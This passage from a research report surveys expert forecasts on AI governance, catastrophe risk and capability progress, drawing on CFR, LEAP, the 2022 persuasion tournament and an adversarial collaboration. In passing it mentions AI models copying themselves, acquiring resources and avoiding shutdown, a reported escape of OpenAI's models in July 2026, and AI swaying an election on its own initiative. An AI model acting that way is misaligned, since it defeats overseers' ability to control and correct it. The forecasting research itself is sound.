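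Brandt and Segal's full report describes this as a judgement about the present, although the question was about 2035. The question also came in the third part of the survey, which about a third of respondents never reached, so the 5 per cent is roughly a dozen people out of 240. Respondents could also choose "neither lagging nor keeping pace", and Brandt and Segal do not report how many did, so the rest did not necessarily expect institutions to fall behind. Even so, very few people in a group that included many current or former officials predicted success.

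Respondents were more hopeful about what might follow a serious AI accident, and over 70 per cent said that one with international repercussions would make governance more coherent. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, conclude from this that an accident is "the most likely trigger for change". But the survey asked only what an accident would do if one happened within three years, not how likely it was or whether anything else was more likely to bring change. The incidents of July 2026, a few weeks after the survey closed, led hundreds of scientists to call for an international regulator, but that is still far from governments creating one.

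The largest group thought that a binding international framework, if one emerged, would result from an agreement between the United States and China. More than half said that a conflict between the two countries would fragment governance further.

The experts were split over how many actors will be able to build frontier AI in 2035. Forty-six per cent leaned towards only two or three, and 54 per cent towards dozens. Only 10 per cent placed themselves near the middle. Brandt and Segal suggest that one side expects progress to keep depending on ever larger and more expensive models, while the other expects new methods or chips to make frontier AI cheap.

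The questionnaire did not say whether an "actor" was a country or a company, which may have caused some of the split. Someone counting countries might count only two at the frontier, the United States and China, while someone counting companies would reach three in America alone, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Age also made a large difference. Sixty-one per cent of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected frontier AI to stay concentrated, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 50 to 64 and 32 per cent of those aged 65 or over. About 57 per cent of all respondents under 65 who gave an age expected concentration. The small majority for wide distribution therefore depends on how many older members CFR reached.

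The number of companies able to build frontier AI matters a great deal for regulation. A government can inspect a handful of large data centres but would struggle to supervise dozens of developers around the world. However, a few dominant companies may be powerful enough to resist supervision. Three quarters of respondents expected groups other than states to gain leverage from AI by 2035, and nearly 70 per cent thought frontier AI companies and large technology firms would gain the most. Respondents also feared regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the bodies meant to oversee them.

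Policy specialists described one way this could happen in another survey, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Respondents complained that senior officials lack technical expertise and depend on AI companies to evaluate AI. One called policymakers "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". A regulator in that position could have strong legal powers but not know when to use them.

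These written comments explain what some specialists fear, but not how common the fear is. They are also not fully independent of the other evidence. The full report on that survey, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and William, 2026), acknowledges support from the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. Tkeshelashvili is also one of the Delphi study's many contributing authors, so the two projects draw on overlapping professional networks.

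## How likely a catastrophe is, and what the estimates depend on

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe range from a small fraction of 1 per cent to 80 per cent. Much of that range arises because studies differ in how much damage counts as a catastrophe and the date by which it must happen. The rest is real disagreement, and researchers have spent months bringing opponents together to find out what they disagree about.

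### The standing panel's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. It began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists and 60 superforecasters. About 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions, and the institute weights their answers to match the American population. Every month panel members forecast events defined precisely enough to check later and explain their reasoning in writing. For many questions they give one forecast for slow AI progress to 2030 and another for rapid progress, using scenarios much like those in Karger and colleagues' study of economists.

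Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the panel forecast major risks. The mildest disaster it considered was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer expected a transport accident or someone deliberately using AI as a weapon.

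A single air crash can kill more than 50 people, so the panel was largely judging whether AI will be to blame for an accident of a size that already happens. Superforecasters gave a higher figure than experts on this question, which suggests that they do not simply dismiss the dangers of AI.

The panel also considered a global catastrophe, in which AI causes the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these chances:

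| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how severe a disaster would become. Some expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

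The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent if AI progress is rapid. The typical expert attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI, which leaves about 5 per cent for other causes. If progress is slow, the typical expert attributed roughly 30 per cent of the total risk to AI. AI's share in that case is 2 per cent, so the total is about 7 per cent, which again leaves about 5 per cent for other causes. Medians do not combine exactly, but the panel seems to see AI as adding to the world's other dangers. Some members objected to separating AI from other causes, arguing that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine.

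In the same survey, the median expert thought that if AI progress is rapid, there is about a 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. The median expert also gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released them.

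### The benefits beside the risks

In June and July 2026 the panel forecast benefits under the same slow and rapid scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. American life expectancy, now 79 years, would reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Advanced economies would grow by 5 per cent a year in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about 2 per cent recently.

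Forecasters had doubts about who would benefit from AI. Many did not expect drugs discovered by AI to reduce deaths much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep existing treatments from patients. They also expected AI to add less to growth in poorer countries than in rich ones. They expected life satisfaction to rise only slightly. The world average was 5.44 on a ten-point scale in 2025, and most forecasts put it at 5.5 to 5.6 in 2040 however AI develops. The average barely changed during the 2008 financial crisis or the Covid pandemic.

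The panel's forecasts of risk and benefit are similar in size. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people today, so an extra 8 percentage points of risk by 2100 means at least 64 million expected deaths. The difference in deaths from the three diseases, 1.15 million a year, would reach that number in 56 years. Both figures are incomplete, since a catastrophe could kill far more than a tenth of humanity, and the disease figure excludes most of the improvements that would lengthen lives by ten years. Someone who accepts all the panel's medians could still argue either way about whether rapid progress is worth its risks.

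### Comparing unlike numbers

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the Delphi panel's estimate of a 21.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030. LEAP's estimate covers another twenty years, so its figure of 62 per cent, though nearly three times as high, is not necessarily more pessimistic.

LEAP's forecasters also gave a one in four chance that their smaller event would come by 2031 if it happened at all. If "at all" means by 2050, the implied chance of such an event by 2031 is about 16 per cent for experts (0.25 × 0.62) and 18 per cent for superforecasters (0.25 × 0.70). Multiplying medians gives only an approximation, but LEAP is the less pessimistic panel when similar dates are compared.

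This is odd, because the Delphi panel was judging something that should be rarer. Its threshold was more than 1 million deaths, compared with 50 for LEAP, and the financial thresholds were practically the same. Any single AI disaster that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion would also meet LEAP's definition. A forecaster considering only such disasters could not consistently give the Delphi question the higher probability, especially since the 21.5 per cent covers only one of 24 kinds of risk.

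Part of the answer is that the Delphi panel also counted intangible harm, and that some members added up many small losses. LEAP's cybercrime forecasts show how large such a total can become. Victims reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. Even with slow AI progress, the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. On that path, the total from 2026 onwards would pass $100 billion in 2029 without any single disaster, although AI would cause only some of it.

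The Delphi figure of 21.5 per cent also assumes no further measures against AI risks, whereas LEAP's forecasters allowed for whatever they thought governments and companies would do. With sensible measures, the Delphi figure was 12 per cent, below LEAP's 16. The Delphi figures are also means, not medians. Some of the remaining difference probably arises because Delphi members rated dangers they specialised in, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much.

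A lower threshold for harm can make a disaster look much more likely. In January 2025, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave an 80 per cent chance that an AI malfunction would kill 100 people or cost $1 billion before 2032 (*Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*). That is about five times LEAP's implied figure for nearly the same period. The death thresholds are similar, but Metaculus's financial threshold is a hundred times lower, and a single widespread software failure could exceed it.

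### Months of debate, little movement

Measuring how much the estimates depend on who makes them requires asking different groups the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to an account that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

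The tournament used the same threshold for a catastrophe that LEAP later used. The median AI expert gave AI a 12 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction. The median superforecaster put these chances at 2.13 and 0.38 per cent. The two groups disagreed about most dangers, and they disagreed most about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that they gave similar answers wherever there was clear past data, as with global warming, and disagreed only about things that had never happened.

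Definitions also complicated these forecasts. Superforecasters gave a 21 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13 per cent chance of AGI by 2070 when it was defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or change the world just as profoundly.

Critics suspected that the sceptics had never heard the case for alarm made well. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive exercise in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls it an adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

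Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. They also recruited eleven concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them. The participants read background material, argued in an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

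Sceptical and concerned participants estimated the probability of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which had just come out.

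Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. It is also not unusual for opponents to leave such projects unpersuaded. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of adversarial collaborations generally, about 34 per cent of participants said their beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent gave complicated answers.

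The tournament and the collaboration make it possible to separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the people:

| Harm caused by AI before 2100 | More worried group | Less worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies (tournament) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction (tournament) | 3% | 0.38% |
| Over 60% of humanity dies (collaboration) | 32% | 1% |
| Extinction or lasting collapse (collaboration) | 20% | 0.12% |

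In the tournament, experts rated catastrophe four times as likely as extinction, and superforecasters rated it nearly six times as likely. The experts' estimates were about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. The estimates therefore depended slightly more on who was asked than on how severe an outcome they were asked about. In the collaboration, who was asked mattered much more, but only because the organisers had picked participants for their opposite views.

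The stricter threshold also affected the two sides of the collaboration differently. Sceptics thought AI was about eight times as likely to kill most people as to cause extinction or lasting collapse, because some people live in remote places and society would fight back. Concerned participants thought it was only 1.6 times as likely, evidently because they believed an AI able to kill most of humanity would probably leave too few survivors to recover.

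### Where the two sides part

Rosenberg and colleagues expected the groups to disagree about the next few years, but developments by 2030 explained little of the gap between them. Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. Sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and concerned participants an 88 per cent chance, that AI will exceed human performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by then.

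The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it will remain to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years, the two groups' estimates were much closer. Concerned participants gave a 40 per cent chance, and sceptics 30 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being. This suggests that many sceptics expect serious trouble, but much later. However, the question also covered different harms, so the results don't show how much of the agreement comes from the longer period.

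A small 2025 study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern. Eight experts put the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029 at 20 per cent, and ten superforecasters put it at 8 per cent. When they assumed that AI could outperform people at month-long research projects, their estimates rose to 20.5 and 18 per cent. But experts gave each of four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of Covid or world energy use doubling in a year, at least an 18 per cent chance, while superforecasters gave each less than 0.5 per cent. A gap remained even when both groups assumed that progress became three or ten times as fast. Economists also disagreed mainly about what faster AI would do, rather than how fast it would come.

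The groups in the collaboration based these forecasts on different views of the world. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents, and asked why people should fare better against something more intelligent than themselves.

Sceptics also argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants argued that many would have to go right for it to survive. The estimated risk depends heavily on which framing is used. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50 per cent chance, the risk is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If survival requires five things to go right, each with a 90 per cent chance, the chance of survival is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, and the risk is about 41 per cent. Both calculations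 assume that the steps are independent, which they probably are not.

Concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that this group has no choice, because predicting a break with the past means explaining why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to history. Another reader replied that this does not make the arguments more reliable, since long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong.

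People who give the same percentage can still disagree about the evidence. One person may say 5 per cent after finding strong reasons to think AI safe, and another because there is hardly any evidence either way. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that the outcome will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. Someone with weak evidence on both sides has more to learn from further research than someone with strong evidence against the danger, even if both give the same number.

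### Facts, forecasts or values

Research could do little to bring the two sides together if they simply cared about different things. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such disputes in 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview series that has featured many prominent AI researchers. They used language models to summarise what each guest said about the risks of AI, break every argument into its premises, and sort the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values.

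They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, including those of guests who had never met, and looked for premises that could not both be true. Where one clash explained several others, they called it a root. LeCun, for example, thinks people can manage the risks of AI as it develops, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control is impossible. The models found seven clashes between their views and three roots: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether past success in countering dangerous technologies is a useful guide when there may be no second chance.

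In disputes about existential risk, 40 per cent of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about current facts and 11 per cent about values. In disputes about jobs, forecasts made up 48 per cent and values 7 per cent. Values seemed to matter more when guests argued about AI companions. One guest pointed to reductions in loneliness, and another did not deny them but doubted that a relationship with a machine was the kind of good that mattered. That part of the study was small, so the difference could be due to chance.

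The method deserves moderate trust. Two doctoral students checked 200 arguments that the models had extracted and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the arguments with summaries that models had also written, and they did not check the later stage, in which models matched premises and labelled the clashes. The percentages come from that stage, and some labels are debatable. For example, the models classed the last of LeCun and Yampolskiy's disputes as factual, although no historical record can show whether the past is a good guide to an unprecedented danger.

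Podcast guests may also leave their values unstated. The models had to infer 42 per cent of the value premises, and could have missed some that people disagree about. The debates were mostly about how dangerous AI is, and values could matter more in an argument about whether curing diseases sooner justifies a given risk of extinction.

Still, the adversarial collaboration supports the main finding using a very different method. Participants had two months to discover a clash of values, but many sceptics found even their own low estimates worrying. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25 per cent chance. People whose estimates differ more than a hundredfold can evidently agree about what would be terrible, and even about what to do.

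### What would change their minds

If the dispute is about how the world works, some observations should change each side's estimates. Participants in the collaboration suggested about 250 such observations, and Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising into questions, nearly all about events by 2030. The table gives each group's median estimate of how likely each event is, followed by the chance of existential catastrophe the group would give if the event happened. Before considering any of these events, one group put the chance of existential catastrophe at 25 per cent and the other at 0.1 per cent.

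| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
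| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% |

Concerned participants would respond mainly to progress in alignment, while sceptics would respond to deadlier technology and to AI causing actual harm. For instance, if an AI system swayed a democratic election on its own initiative, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk to at least 1 per cent. Each group would also learn most if people it already trusts changed their minds. That may be sensible, since those people would presumably have seen new evidence, but it makes agreement harder to reach.

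Several widely discussed developments would not change the risk estimate of the median member of either group. These include American economic growth above 4 per cent a year, AI systems that write successful apps and review articles, and a law requiring AI systems to be tested before release.

These answers are rough, because participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions. In one quick forecast, concerned participants said that a series of increasingly deadly AI accidents would raise the risk to 37 per cent. When they spent about an hour on a version of the same question, they said such accidents would lower the risk to 17 per cent. A disaster can be evidence that AI is dangerous, but it can also lead governments to act in time.

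The question most likely to narrow the gap was whether METR, or a similar organisation, will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a test. Even so, the answer would narrow the gap between one typical pair by only about one point on average. A sceptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake put the risk at 0.2 per cent, and a concerned participant they call Yael put it at 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 points. If an evaluator reports these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 per cent and Blake's would hardly change, widening the gap to 30.3 points. If no evaluator does, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4 per cent and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Their combined forecasts give such a finding about a 22 per cent chance, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points.

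The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 came close to showing one of the abilities the question covers, but an evaluator would also have to conclude that models can copy themselves and avoid being switched off. Even that finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe only from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If 2030 ends without it, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 per cent to about 23.

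## How accurate expert forecasts about AI have been

Forecasts of catastrophe mostly concern dates decades away, so nobody can yet tell which are right. But many forecasts of what AI would be able to do can already be checked. In these, experts have underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it, especially in mathematics, though a few forecasts were nearly exact.

### Forecasts overtaken early

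In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, famous problems in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. Mathematicians had solved only one of them. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). For 2030, a quarter of experts said 10 per cent or less and another quarter said 50 per cent or more.

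On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge directed the search and that, by his account, Claude supplied an important idea near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines of code. Two organisations that develop software and libraries for computer-checked proofs endorsed it the next day.

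AI researchers had expected this to take much longer. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving problems of this kind within 27 years, by about 2050. Alpöge's role makes the comparison inexact, because respondents may have been imagining an AI working alone.

The panel's 20 per cent was not necessarily a mistake, since one in five events with that probability should happen. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) gives a further reason not to judge the panel too early. Suppose a panel gives each of a hundred events a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2030. In 2026, anyone checking the forecasts can count only the events that have already happened, which make the forecasts look too low. The other events may still happen, so they don't yet count in the panel's favour. Lehmann simulated a forecaster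 who knew every probability exactly, and even this forecaster's estimates looked too low until all the deadlines had passed.

To get round this, Lehmann suggests assuming a constant yearly chance and working out what a forecast implied for the time that has passed. On that assumption, a 20 per cent chance by the end of 2030 implies about 5 per cent by November 2026. Experts who expected AI to keep improving would have put more of the probability in later years, so the implied figure is probably lower. The proof was therefore a real surprise to the median expert, but it is only one event.

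Another of the panel's forecasts proved too low within weeks. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, members forecast the best score an AI would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

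The test had only 15 hard problems, so 33 per cent is five correct answers and the forecast of 14 per cent is about two. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. By that measure, GPT-5.2 added two problems to the three AI could already solve.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time. METR, which maintains this measure, defines length as the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

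Lehmann's warning also applies to both forecasts. A record score can only rise, so a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong as soon as the record passes it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until its deadline.

### The tournament of 2022

Questions whose deadlines have passed provide a fairer test. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. Four of these were about tests of AI, and the table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

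| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Even people who feared rapid progress did not expect the Olympiad result. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records a bet with Paul Christiano in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, gave AI a 16 per cent chance of winning a gold medal by 2025. Forecasters caught up shortly before it happened. In March 2025 the median date on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) was December 2025, though only 21 people had answered and the question required a publicly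 available model.

Grey and Segerie describe two other forecasting contests, one beginning in 2021 and the other covering 2023, that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised. Participants in both also underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and AI experts expected even less progress than the forecasters did. In the 2022 tournament, the experts expected more progress than the forecasters, so these results do not show that experts are always more accurate about AI.

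Experts' forecasts of climate technology are another reason for doubt. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about the first and less accurate about the second. This suggests that some of their success with AI came from general optimism about technology.

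Across all the questions, experts in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individuals in neither group beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a good reason to pay more attention to a panel's median than to the forecast of any famous member.

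### Forecasts for 2025

The most accurate forecasts came from a much less typical group. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people on what would happen by the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, later reviewed the results with the survey's organisers.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
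| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

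Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. Every deadline had passed, so the surprisingly early events that Lehmann describes cannot distort the comparison. But the forecasts covered only a year, and the organisers recruited participants through a newsletter and social media. Half of the participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Their results therefore cannot show how well a typical AI researcher would have done.

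Even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was partly out of date, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Revenue forecasts are among the few economic forecasts about AI that anyone can check so far, but their accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate the others will be. Revenue measures what customers paid for AI, not whether AI made them more productive or replaced their workers. The economists' main forecasts of growth and employment are for 2030 and 2050.

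The heads of AI companies have also predicted what AI would do by specific dates, and some of these predictions clearly overestimated progress. Murphy and colleagues quote Elon Musk, who wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025. In May 2026 the best model METR had tested still failed about a fifth of software tasks that take an expert three hours. Anthropic's chief executive predicted that AI would do 90 per cent of American coding within six months, which one LEAP expert called "a fantastic dud". By May 2026, however, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of new code at Anthropic, so at least within that company he was wrong mainly about the date.

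### How experts revise their forecasts

AI researchers' forecasts changed suddenly between 2022 and 2023. In surveys by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast for a 50% chance of human-level AI, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 2047. The forecast for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between the last two surveys.

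Forecasts for specific tasks hardly changed over the same year. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, though it moved later for 11 of them. Researchers seem to have revised their overall expectations for AI more than their expectations for individual tasks.

The shorter timeline in the 2023 forecast is more likely a reaction to the new models than the result of habit alone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises habit as a possible explanation. Experts have long tended to say that AGI is 15 to 25 years away, whenever they are asked, and the 2023 forecast of 2047 was 24 years ahead. But the 2016 and 2022 forecasts were 45 and 38 years ahead, outside that range.

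LEAP asked about AGI in its April and May 2026 survey and published the results in June. It defined AGI as commercially available AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

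The experts gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century. If it does, they put the chance of it arriving by 2050 at 50 per cent, and by 2065 at 75 per cent. Their overall chances are therefore 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the date by which they think AGI is more likely than not falls between those years.

The institute published no earlier AGI date from the panel to compare with 2050, but members forecast AI's effect on society by 2040 more than once. They used a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, which roughly halved the gap between them. Most members changed their forecast by no more than a point, and 11 per cent lowered theirs by more than a point. All of them answered before OpenAI's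 models escaped in July and before the Riemann proof.

Professional forecasters have also had to revise their view of how well AI can compete with them. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people at forecasting social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says this was probably true then but AI is now close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the Forecasting Research Institute has published similar evidence. Its July 2026 report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found that the best systems were probably level with superforecasters on its ongoing test.

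A draw is still consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events.

### Votes reported as probabilities

LEAP's most quoted early result was partly a reporting error. When the institute published its first findings on 10 November 2025, it said that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28 per cent chance of "slow" progress. The questionnaire had instead asked experts what percentage of panel members would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

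In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard first argued, on 14 November, that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher, and might push respondents towards high forecasts. Connacher Murphy, one of the researchers, defended the scenarios but agreed that the report should have said "best matching". On 20 November Bouchard added the more serious objection that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate who is forecast to win 55 per cent of the vote might have a 90 per cent chance of winning.

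A blogger known as titotal raised the point with the institute. The blogger's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a confusion between three questions. The questionnaire was about what share of the panel will choose "rapid", a footnote described the answers as the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the main text presented them as the probability of rapid progress.

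An expert's forecast of the panel's vote can differ greatly from her own probability for the outcome. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. She expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20 per cent to choose it by mistake if it does not. The average vote share she expects is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 per cent. That is her best answer under the panel's scoring rule, which penalises the square of the error, but anyone who read it as her probability of rapid progress would overstate her belief by 13 points.

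Nobody knows how many respondents reasoned this way. The question came with more than three pages of description, and at least one superforecaster later admitted he had misread it. Many others may have given their own probability of rapid progress. If so, the original report would have been roughly right by accident.

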